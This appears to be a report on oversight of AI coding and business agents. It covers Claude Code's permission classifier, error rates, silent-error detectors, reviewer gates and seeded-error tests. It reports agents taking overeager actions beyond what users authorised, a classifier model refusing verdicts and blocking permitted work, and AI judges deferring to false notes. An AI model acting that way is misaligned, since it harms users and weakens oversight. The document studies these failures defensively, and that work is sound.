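If the invoice agent ran in Claude Code, reading a PDF would fall into the first tier, and saving the extracted amount in the project folder would fall into the second. A command that sends a payment to the bank would go to the classifier.

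The classifier works in two stages. First it gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass, and only the rest go to the slower second stage, where the classifier reasons step by step about the same input before deciding.

The classifier compares the action with more than twenty block rules, such as those against mass deletion of cloud storage, turning off logs and deploying to production. It then checks whether any exceptions apply and whether the user authorised the action. It treats anything the agent chose to do by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a user's consent can override most of the rules, but not the one against sending sensitive data outside.

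### What the classifier sees

The classifier sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the tool results.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to make a bad decision. An agent about to delete a shared file might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, and a classifier that read this might allow it. The experiment by Kodathala and colleagues supports withholding explanations, because the approving models caught far more attacks when they read the actual tool call instead of the agent's description.

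Tool results can contain text from strangers, which might also influence the classifier. But if the classifier doesn't see tool results and the agent cancels job 123, a number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went too far. Using only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

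Later versions also give the classifier a few selected facts. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. This gives the classifier some evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account.

### The first published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had tried to do something harmful that went beyond the user's request.

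| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also overturns some correct decisions to block.

The 0.4% comes to about 40 actions and is fairly precise. The 17% comes to only nine actions out of 52. With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is

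(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) ≈ 0.196 ± 0.102

so the true miss rate for actions like these could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may also be more likely to miss those.

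### When consent to one thing passes for consent to another

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites a branch's history. The user never mentioned overwriting anything. The classifier can also treat one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later.

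The same could happen if Alice told the invoice agent to "sort out the Brandt Paper invoices" and it released three payments. Her request looks like consent because it is about those invoices, but she may only have wanted the agent to find the missing order numbers.

Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good. Its documentation now asks users to be specific. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't lift a block unless the user also names the branch, and the approval normally covers only one action.

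#### Ambiguous requests

Vague requests make this problem much worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later gave the same tasks to newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions. It blocked the other 46%, but also blocked 37% of the authorised actions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was also inconsistent, approving 10 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions in one repeat test and 16 in the next.

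However, the classifier often had no way to know the right answer. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions by all three agents, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. A human approver with the same information would have had to guess or ask.

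Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had each product judge the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The clearer requests also helped the agents, which took no out-of-scope actions in 384 repeat runs of the full tasks. These are best-case results, because the added rules came from the answer key and were therefore complete. A company writing its own rules will probably forget some.

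Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier didn't have the same effect. The model refused to give a verdict in every second-stage check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so misses appeared to fall from 10 to 1 of the 24. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongly blocked actions rose from 23 to 134.

For the invoice agent, this favours an instruction such as "draft payments for tonight's invoices, don't release any, and don't change supplier records" over "handle tonight's invoices".

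### When control returns to a person

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue. Stopping the whole session would be impractical because many blocks are mistakes. For example, if 10 of 10,000 actions were overeager, the classifier would block about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user whether to allow the action. Approving it turns auto mode back on. The limits guard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, reaching twenty blocks by chance would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so a session that gets there sooner probably has a specific problem. Anthropic says the usual problem is that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems.

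An unattended run has nobody to ask for approval, so Claude Code originally ended the run when it reached either limit. According to a September 2026 copy of Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, the agent now skips the blocked action and keeps working, unless the company has set up another way to request approval.

The new behaviour keeps a few false alarms from making a long task fail, but it makes silent errors more likely. If a run continues past a block, it may finish normally with a step missing, such as the upload of one supplier's draft payment, and this is harder to notice than a run that stopped overnight. The company can have Claude Code send every denial to one of the company's own programs, which could list them for the reviewer in the morning.

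Claude Code also denies an action if the classifier's check fails or returns no usable answer, so an unattended run can leave work unfinished for this reason too.

### A permitted action with a wrong amount

The classifier judges whether an action is authorised and safe, not whether it is correct. Suppose the invoice agent has permission to draft payments and drafts one of €2,040 to Brandt Paper. The user asked for drafts, Brandt Paper is a regular supplier, and a draft destroys nothing, so there is no reason for the classifier to block it. The classifier also can't detect the €200 credit, because the invoice text is a tool result, which the classifier doesn't receive. If the agent instead writes €2,040 into a spreadsheet in the project folder, the edit isn't sent to the classifier.

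The classifier also can't notice an invoice that the workflow never fetched.

Even for dangerous actions, the text of a command may not be enough to judge the risk. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same command can have different effects in different projects, so an approver that reads only the request and the command can't tell a harmless case from a harmful one.

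The company therefore needs detectors for wrong results whether a person or a classifier approves the agent's actions.

### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

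Anthropic reports that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Because auto mode was still optional, the comparison wasn't randomised, and users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Even under manual approval, about half of active command-line users had set rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and auto mode suspends the broadest of those rules. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody reviewed.

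The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions. For example, manual mode and auto mode would be equally safe if each had five seriously harmful sessions out of 1,000. But if the safety system flagged 80 of the manual sessions and 208 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so the comparison is weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

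### Replacing prompts and keeping a named person

The main argument for replacing prompts with a classifier is that people often approve actions without looking closely. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample wasn't representative, but the results suggest that warning people about the risks won't be enough to make them read every prompt.

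Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for someone who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every approval prompt carefully.

A classifier also can't be held responsible for its decisions. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding tools with their terms of service. Cursor's documentation describes a product that evaluates code changes and can record an approval, while its terms leave the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion. A company that lets software approve actions may therefore still be responsible for the outcome, even though nobody reviewed the action beforehand.

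Keeping a person's name on the record only partly solves this because, as Farrag and Saber note, an approval doesn't show what the person understood. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. To do that, a named approver needs enough time and evidence to refuse.

Comparing the cost of a human review with the harm it could prevent suggests where to keep one. Suppose that one in 1,000 changes of a certain type is harmful, the classifier misses 17% of the harmful ones, and a ten-minute human review costs €10 and catches a quarter of those misses. By the earlier rule, the review is worthwhile if a harmful change would cost more than €10 / (0.001 × 0.17 × 0.25), or about €235,000. Deleting a company's main customer database could easily cost that much, but restarting a test server wouldn't.

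Similarly, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had also recommended using the mode in isolated environments, where an action the classifier misses can do less damage, but by September the documentation treated isolation as optional.

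Users can keep a human check on chosen actions while auto mode handles the rest. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule prompts the user before the classifier evaluates the action. Telling the agent to "wait until I review" also works, but Claude Code can lose that message when it shortens a long conversation, so a rule is safer.

An ask rule isn't enough for supplier payments, because nobody is there at night to answer the prompt, and the rule matches the wording of a command instead of its effect. The classifier could approve routine actions while the agent reads invoices and prepares drafts, but the release step would still need its hard gate.

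## Detecting silent errors between gates

An approval classifier can't identify a payment that is €200 too high, and the reviewer at the release gate may not notice it either. Detectors can check every invoice for such errors. Some failed checks prove that at least one figure is wrong, while others show only that something is unusual.

### Exact identities

An exact identity is an equation that must hold if the data is correct. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice system that checks, within a small tolerance, that the subtotal plus tax equals the total and that the line items add up to the header total.

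Leaving tax aside, the amount due on the Brandt Paper invoice should equal goods minus credits. If the agent extracts €2,040 of goods, a €200 credit and €2,040 due, the check fails, because 2,040 − 200 = 1,840. At least one of the three figures must be wrong, but the check can't identify which one. The mistake may be the supplier's rather than the agent's.

A passed check proves less than a failed one, because the equation can hold even when the record is wrong. If the agent overlooks the credit line, it records €2,040 of goods, no credits and €2,040 due, which passes. The program therefore has to search the original invoice for credits itself. In Gosmar and Zenezini's system, a passed check raises the confidence score of the fields involved to near certainty, which saves review time but could let an error like this skip review.

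#### SilentGuard's count identity

When a tool returns a single number, the result can't be checked by adding up its parts. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) presents SilentGuard, which handles this case by sending extra queries to the same service.

Suppose the company has ten unpaid invoices, four of them from Brandt Paper. A correct service would return:

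- unpaid and from Brandt Paper: 4
- unpaid and not from Brandt Paper: 6
- unpaid: 10

The first two counts add up to the third. If the service ignores the supplier filter, all three queries return 10, and 10 + 10 ≠ 10. In general, for any conditions *A* and *B*,

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

where *N* is the number of matching records. SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition in a request, using two extra queries each time.

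Faults like this are common. Dip and colleagues sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public services used in research, and 11 of them responded to at least one mistake with a success status and a wrong or incomplete result. One ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. When a request exceeded the page limit, six of 14 services returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. A mailbox that returns 180 of 200 invoices could have the same fault.

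#### After a failed check

When a result fails a check, SilentGuard sends the same request again and accepts the new result if it passes. If an exact check fails twice, SilentGuard removes the number from the response before the agent sees it. It then rejects any answer based on an unchecked count, and after two rejections it reports that the count can't be determined.

Some of SilentGuard's other checks are rules learned from past results, and these rules can be wrong. A learned rule can do more than trigger a warning only if its estimated false alarm rate is 1% or less, which requires at least 98 correct examples. No learned rule in the experiments had that many.

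Dip and colleagues tested the count identity on a catalogue of 400 records with deliberate faults. The agents had to count the records that met two or three conditions.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers, average of seven open models | Wrong answers, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% |
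| Withhold the number | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The open models mostly reported the number despite being warned, so detecting an error achieves little if the agent can ignore the warning. Withholding the number didn't reduce average accuracy when the service worked properly.

The error rate is low because the models refuse to answer. With a faulty service, the open models using SilentGuard gave no count in 95.8% of runs, and their share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The invoice workflow can do better by holding the invoice for a person to review.

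The count identity raised no false alarms on 49 correct answers from real services. It did worse on six new kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues wrote after finishing the method. Without a check, 132 of 216 counts were wrong. SilentGuard withheld 79 of these (60%), but it also withheld 43 of the 84 correct counts because the fault had affected the extra queries.

The other 53 wrong counts satisfied the identity. For example, if a service treats two invoices from "Brandt Paper Services" as Brandt Paper's, it returns 6 and 4 instead of 4 and 6. The sum is still 10, so the check passes.

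Dip and colleagues also tried a version that recalculated a failed count using another method. On the new faults, it gave 102 wrong answers and marked 49 of them as verified. A detector that finds the missed credit should therefore hold the payment and leave it to the reviewer to change the amount to €1,840.

Repeating a request is safe when the request only reads data. Another method in the study sent every request twice, which repeated actions such as bookings and payments an average of 2.36 times per run. The company should never check a payment by sending it again.

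### Reconciliation with an independent source

Reconciliation compares a result with a record from another source. The purchase order for €2,040 matches the wrong payment because it shows what the company originally ordered. A goods receipt updated after the return shows what the company kept, so comparing all three documents would reveal the €200 difference.

In one test in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), an agent must match six invoices line by line with purchase orders and goods receipts. In one version, a receipt changes because the company has rejected some units. In another, the accounting system returns "submitted" for the first posting, and the agent has to read the ledger to find out what happened.

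A mismatch between two records is weaker evidence of an error than a broken identity, because both records can be correct. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) lists common complications, such as variations in supplier names, payments split across periods, and differences between invoice and payment dates. It also notes that missing invoice numbers prevent duplicate detection. A check against the bank statement should therefore allow a few days for a transfer to appear and match on several fields.

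The two records also have to be independent. If the agent's extracted amount goes into both the draft payment and the accounts, comparing them only confirms that the system copied the number correctly.

*OpenComputer* (2026) shows the value of checking the actual result. A program that read the application's final state agreed with human judgements on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a language model that inspected the agent's steps agreed on 95.

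### Expected work that never arrived

None of these checks will run on an invoice the workflow never fetched. To detect missing work, the company needs an expectation that comes from outside the workflow:

- A separate program counts the invoices in the mailbox and compares that number with the number fetched.
- Every morning, each fetched invoice has to be paid, held, rejected or marked as failed. If the workflow fetched 200 and these add up to 197, three have disappeared.
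- Another machine expects a "finished" message by six o'clock and alerts someone if none arrives, which covers the night when the scheduler never starts the workflow.
- A list of regular bills shows that the electricity invoice normally comes by the fifth of the month.

The first two are close to exact identities. The last proves only that something is late, possibly the electricity company.

These checks have to distinguish an empty mailbox from one they couldn't open, which the blocked diagnostic tools in Wu's system failed to do. Wu's team now records permission errors separately from empty results. Its monitoring script also updates a file regularly, and an independent job raises an alarm if the file gets too old.

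### Statistical change

A statistical detector looks for results that differ from the usual pattern. Suppose an agent processes 200 invoices a night and 5% of them contain a credit, which is ten a night on average. If an update to the PDF reader makes the agent miss every credit, the count falls to zero. A count of zero would occur by chance only about once in 28,000 nights (0.95²⁰⁰), so the detector should alert someone immediately, even at night.

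If the agent misses one of the ten, the count falls to nine, which is normal. Even after a month of missing one credit in ten, the total would be about 270 instead of 300, less than two standard deviations below average. Statistical checks are therefore good at finding a sudden, widespread fault but poor at finding individual errors. An unusual count can also have a harmless cause, such as suppliers issuing fewer credits in August.

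Software can learn what is normal for each field. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) derives rules from past tool results or published data formats, such as a rule that prices are always positive. On faults based on reports of real incidents, detection fell to 46% for the kinds that the learned rules didn't cover. When Dip and colleagues applied such rules to plausible wrong counts, the rules fired in only 3.5% of faulty runs, compared with 6.2% of correct ones. They might also miss an error in a draft of €2,040 to a regular supplier, because the amount is just as plausible.

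#### How much the length of a run predicts

A detector can also compare a whole run with earlier ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests whether such detectors do better than very simple rules. Its dataset, SILENT-Bench, contains runs in which agents handle simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. A run counted as a failure if it left the database in the wrong state, whatever the agent told the customer.

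Naagarajan and Streif then replayed the failed runs to find where each had gone wrong. A program applied the correct actions to a fresh database to get the target state, then looked for the first point in the agent's run after which those actions could no longer produce that state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a point. In the others, the agent had stopped too early or handed the customer to a person, and they labelled the step where it gave up as the decisive one.

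This labelling makes it easy for a tool to look accurate. On three sets of runs where most failures were of this kind, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading the runs. On failures with a decisive step that the replay could confirm, the rule did little better than chance. It is a useful baseline for companies comparing tools that locate errors.

Naagarajan and Streif used AUROC to measure how well a detector identifies failed runs. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

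| What the detector used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Difference in wording from successful runs | 0.55 |
| Difference in the model's internal activity from successful runs | 0.79 |

Length predicted failure in the airline tasks (0.74), where failing agents worked longer before giving up, but not in the shop tasks (0.46). The model's internal activity was the best signal, but many companies can't measure it because they access the model through a commercial service. The score for internal activity also fell to 0.62 on a set of failures in which no tool reported an error.

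The detection test used Llama-3.1-8B as its agent, an old, small model that failed about 90% of its runs, so the exact scores may not apply to current agents. In the invoice workflow, run length probably can't be used to detect a missed credit, because the agent takes the same steps whether or not it misses one.

### A model judging the output

A language model can check whether the draft payment matches the original invoice. This might catch kinds of error that nobody has written a rule for, but it provides the weakest evidence because the result is only a model's judgment.

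In Advani's tests on customer-service runs, none of five judge models exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at distinguishing false claims of success from true ones. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies in labelled runs reached 0.83. The judges tended to rate runs as successful when the closing message was confident. Naagarajan and Streif's judge did even worse, labelling 99% of runs as failures. All of these judges are from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

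Advani also reports that when the classifier and the best judge each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%. These figures exaggerate the difference because false successes were much rarer in the classifier's test. The published precision and recall imply that they made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could have found only about 22% of the false successes.

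How well a judge catches errors depends heavily on the evidence it receives. Dip and colleagues had a judge examine each count and withheld those it flagged as suspicious. When the judge received only the task, the request and the response, 70.8% of the agents' answers were still wrong. When it also received the extra queries from the count identity, this fell to 6.1%. An invoice judge should therefore get the original PDF and the exact payment instead of the agent's summary.

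Combining methods still leaves many silent errors. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes RADAR, a data-analysis agent that tracks the sources of its evidence and validates its work as it runs. RADAR made silent errors on 289 of 1,054 tasks (27%), compared with 405 for an earlier agent that also checked its own work.

### How many alarms reach a reviewer

Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong invoices and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. On an average night with two wrong invoices and 198 correct ones, it gives these results:

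| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Not flagged | 0.4 | 188.1 | 188.5 |

Only about one in seven flagged invoices is wrong, but checking them takes 23 minutes, about 6% of the 400 minutes needed for the whole batch. If the reviewer catches half of the errors in the invoices they check, checking only the flagged ones finds 0.8 errors a night, compared with one for a full review.

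A flagged invoice has about a 14% chance of being wrong, instead of 1%. A €2 check is therefore justified when the avoidable loss is at least about €29 (2 / (0.139 × 0.5)), down from €400.

False alarms add up quickly when a company has several detectors. If five detectors each wrongly flag 5% of correct invoices, independently of one another, together they would flag about 23% of them, or 45 a night. Exact identities are valuable partly because they can run on everything and add few false alarms.

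Naagarajan and Streif report a similar problem with their best combination of signals, which catches about 63% of failures but also flags 10% of successful runs. They calculate that if 1% of runs fail, only 6% of its alarms are real. They recommend setting the threshold by how many alarms people can handle, and using the detector to rank runs for review.

### How detectors and gates work together

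At the release gate, someone has to approve all 200 payments, but the detectors can be used to select which ones get a full review. In Gosmar and Zenezini's system, invoices go to a reviewer if they fail a check or have a confidence score below a set level, usually between 80% and 90%. Reviewing a flagged document takes about 45 seconds, compared with about 120 seconds to process an invoice entirely by hand.

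The result of a check can also be evidence for the reviewer if it includes the figures. A reviewer can confirm "goods €2,040, credit €200, draft €2,040" in seconds but can do little with "amount suspicious".

An alert may also be more useful if it suggests what to do next. When Panthi and Abdelfattah added warnings to suspicious tool results, agents completed 28.1% of tasks instead of 10.9%. The improvement disappeared when the warning no longer listed other tools the agent could try. The experiment didn't test human reviewers, but an alert such as "compare with the goods receipt" would at least save Alice from working out where to look.

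Reviewers' corrections can feed back into the detectors. When a reviewer corrects a field in Gosmar and Zenezini's system, the software adds the correction to the agent's instructions as an example and applies it to similar documents waiting in the queue. On 100 documents, accuracy was 92.5% with automatic checks alone and 98.5% with human reviewers. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from reusing corrections, since the reviewers also fixed the documents directly. A mistaken correction could spread through the queue, so someone should check how corrections change other documents.

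Turning a correction into a check that runs on everything is more reliable than writing a note to be careful. Wu records no repeats of mistakes that the team had begun scanning for automatically across the whole codebase. Every recorded repeat involved a mistake that the team had fixed in only one place.

### Three ways a gate can hide an error

#### The reviewer sees corrupted data

If the invoice PDF loads without the page that lists the credit, and the review screen shows the workflow's incomplete copy, Alice can't find the credit however carefully she reads. Her approval then makes the wrong amount look more trustworthy, and the evidence snapshot saves the same incomplete invoice.

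The reviewer needs a source that doesn't depend on the earlier steps. The review screen should load the original attachment from the mailbox with a different PDF reader from the agent's, and show how many pages the file contains. Automatically comparing page counts before extraction would catch missing pages even earlier.

#### An approval discourages later checks

Someone who sees that Alice has approved a payment may check it less carefully. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found a similar effect in language models that judge agents' work and can inspect files and databases. They added a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the model and dataset.

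In about 70% of these reversals by two Claude models, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion, and then deferred to the note. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work changed about one in ten correct verdicts.

An approval corresponds to a false note of success. On four of the five datasets, such notes did less damage than false notes of failure, so the 40% figure may overstate the problem for approvals. The experiment also didn't test people.

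Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but never removed it, so it's safer to hide the earlier approval until the second reviewer or model has recorded a verdict. Checks by ordinary software, such as the comparison with the bank statement, should run on every payment, including those already approved.

#### An empty queue looks healthy

If the detector crashes before it examines any invoices, it sends nothing to the reviewer. Alice opens an empty queue and concludes that the overnight run went well. The same happens if the workflow fetches no invoices, or if the detector runs but its checks are empty, like the 67 in Wu's system.

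The review queue should show how many items reached each stage. "200 in the mailbox, 200 fetched, 200 checked, none flagged" is more reassuring than "no items to review", which could also appear if the workflow had failed to fetch anything. Separate programs should produce these counts, and the alert for a mismatch should run on a different machine from the workflow, so that one crash doesn't stop both.

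The expected number of alarms also helps reveal failures. With an average of 11.5 flagged invoices a night, an empty queue would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 nights, so it almost certainly means that something has broken. With a more precise detector that wrongly flags only one in 1,000 correct invoices, the average falls to 1.8 and the queue would be empty about one night in six. In that case, the company could add a harmless test invoice with a known error each night and raise an alarm if it doesn't reach the queue.

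## Testing a gate and tracing what it missed

Even if all 200 invoices reach the review queue, the company can't tell from the queue how many errors its reviewers miss. The most direct way to find out is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose such a test for companies whose agents do AI research. Each company would plant flaws throughout its agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that gets past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues know of outside tests of the monitors, but of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. (Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers saw an agent's commands directly, with no monitor in between.)

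### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have much more experience with seeded errors. Many use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who notices a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a test. If it was, they examine the bag again without the fake item, in case the bag also contains a real threat.

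*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. The system added fake items to 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew about the tests. The paper compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

Screeners who caught more fake items also tended to catch more real ones. But they caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the fake ones. A seeded-error score is therefore better for comparing reviewers or months than for estimating how many real errors people catch.

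Unrealistic images may explain part of the difference. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a sample of test images, and 34% showed visible artifacts, an unrealistic scenario or both. Scores also rose over four years at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, perhaps because screeners improved or came to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

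Measuring one person's performance takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener were enough for a rough comparison, in which 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Later, when most screeners scored highly, meeting the same standard took 189 tests. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend a higher standard, which would have taken between 159 and 324 tests.

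US airports check screeners' scores every month and retrain those who fall below a target, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office. The average screener at the European airport saw only about 58 fake items a month, so a single month's score would have been a poor basis for deciding whom to retrain.

### Planting errors in the invoice queue

The company could start with tonight's invoices that contain a credit. If the agent has correctly drafted a payment of €1,840, the test software shows the reviewer a draft of €2,040 instead. After the reviewer decides, the software reveals the test and shows the real draft for a decision.

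Where the company plants an error determines what the test measures. Planting an error in the draft just before the reviewer opens it tests only the reviewer. Sending the mailbox a test invoice with an oddly placed credit tests the agent, the detectors and the reviewer together.

#### Choosing realistic errors

The best source of seeded errors is the list of real mistakes that reviewers, detectors and suppliers have already found. The seeded set should include small errors and missing information as well as obviously wrong totals.

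*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows that a test can easily be too simple. Litvak planted errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to find them, but the first set was so basic that the models quickly reached the maximum score. On a harder set of 100 errors, some made by deleting a key sentence, the best system scored 71. Litvak doesn't know how closely these errors resemble those in real papers.

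Human reviewers are also more likely to catch larger errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the changes when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off.

A test result can therefore depend heavily on the mix of easy and hard errors. Suppose reviewers catch 27 of 30 easy test errors and three of 30 hard ones, or 50% overall. If four out of five real errors are hard, they will catch only about 26% of real errors.

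#### Keeping them harmless

A seeded error must not cause a real payment, even if the reviewer approves it. Each test draft should have an identifier that the reviewer and the agent can't see, and the component that contacts the bank should refuse any payment with that identifier. The draft can also name an account that belongs to the company, so the money stays with the company if the block fails. The company should test the block before seeding any errors.

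The decision record also has to show that the error was planted as a test. Otherwise, someone might count it as the agent's mistake, or the software might add the reviewer's correction to the agent's instructions.

#### Telling reviewers

Reviewers should know that tests occur and what the company will do with the results, but not which invoices are tests. Secret tests might give more natural results at first, but reviewers who discover one may feel tricked and stop trusting the process.

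Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests plausibly overstate real detection because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Frequent tests also make errors more common, and people tend to report a larger share of errors when they see them more often. If the company plants errors all year, this extra care becomes part of how the gate normally works, but if it stops after two weeks, the measured detection rate will probably be too high for the rest of the year.

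It may be unwise to emphasise to reviewers how rare errors are. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer could look up figures to check a draft. When the researchers told it, truthfully, that 2% of drafts contained an error, it checked nothing in about three out of four cases. The experiment tested one model and no people, but a person might respond the same way.

### What 60 seeded errors can show

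Suppose the company plants six errors a night for ten nights, and its reviewers catch 30 of the 60. The detection rate is 50%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 38% to 62%.

A detection rate between 38% and 62% is a precise enough estimate for some decisions. If a review costs €2 and the error rate is 1%, a detection rate of 38% makes reviews worthwhile when the average avoidable loss per error is more than about €530. At 62%, the threshold is about €320. If the average avoidable loss is €1,600, the company should keep the reviews in either case. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many seeded errors.

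The interval accounts only for random variation, not for seeded errors that are easier to catch than real ones or for kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

The company also needs to count how many correct invoices reviewers flag, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 60. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors overall and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

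A test can also cover what happens after the reviewer's decision. Jarmak recommends tracing an action from approval, through any changes, to its final effect, to see whether a rejection blocks every path and whether a changed action needs a new approval. Jarmak's own approval queue failed this audit. If the reviewer rejects a draft containing a seeded error, the company can check that the draft never reaches the component that contacts the bank.

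### Re-examining approved work

Rechecking a random sample of approved payments can find mistakes that nobody thought to plant. A second person checks each payment against the original invoice, the order and the bank statement, without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

This is a slow way to measure rare errors. Suppose the second person checks 300 payments and finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. But 1% of invoices were wrong before anyone reviewed them, so ten hours of checking haven't shown that the gate reduces errors.

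A quick approximation for the upper limit is three divided by the number of payments checked:

| Payments checked, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 600 | 0.5% | 20 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |

These limits assume that the second person misses nothing. If they catch only half of the errors, the limits double.

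Seeded errors measure detection much faster than re-examination does. To see how reviewers handle 60 real errors, someone would have to check about 6,000 invoices independently, which would take 200 hours. Re-examining a small sample is still worthwhile, because a single surprising error can lead to a new detector and a new kind of seeded error.

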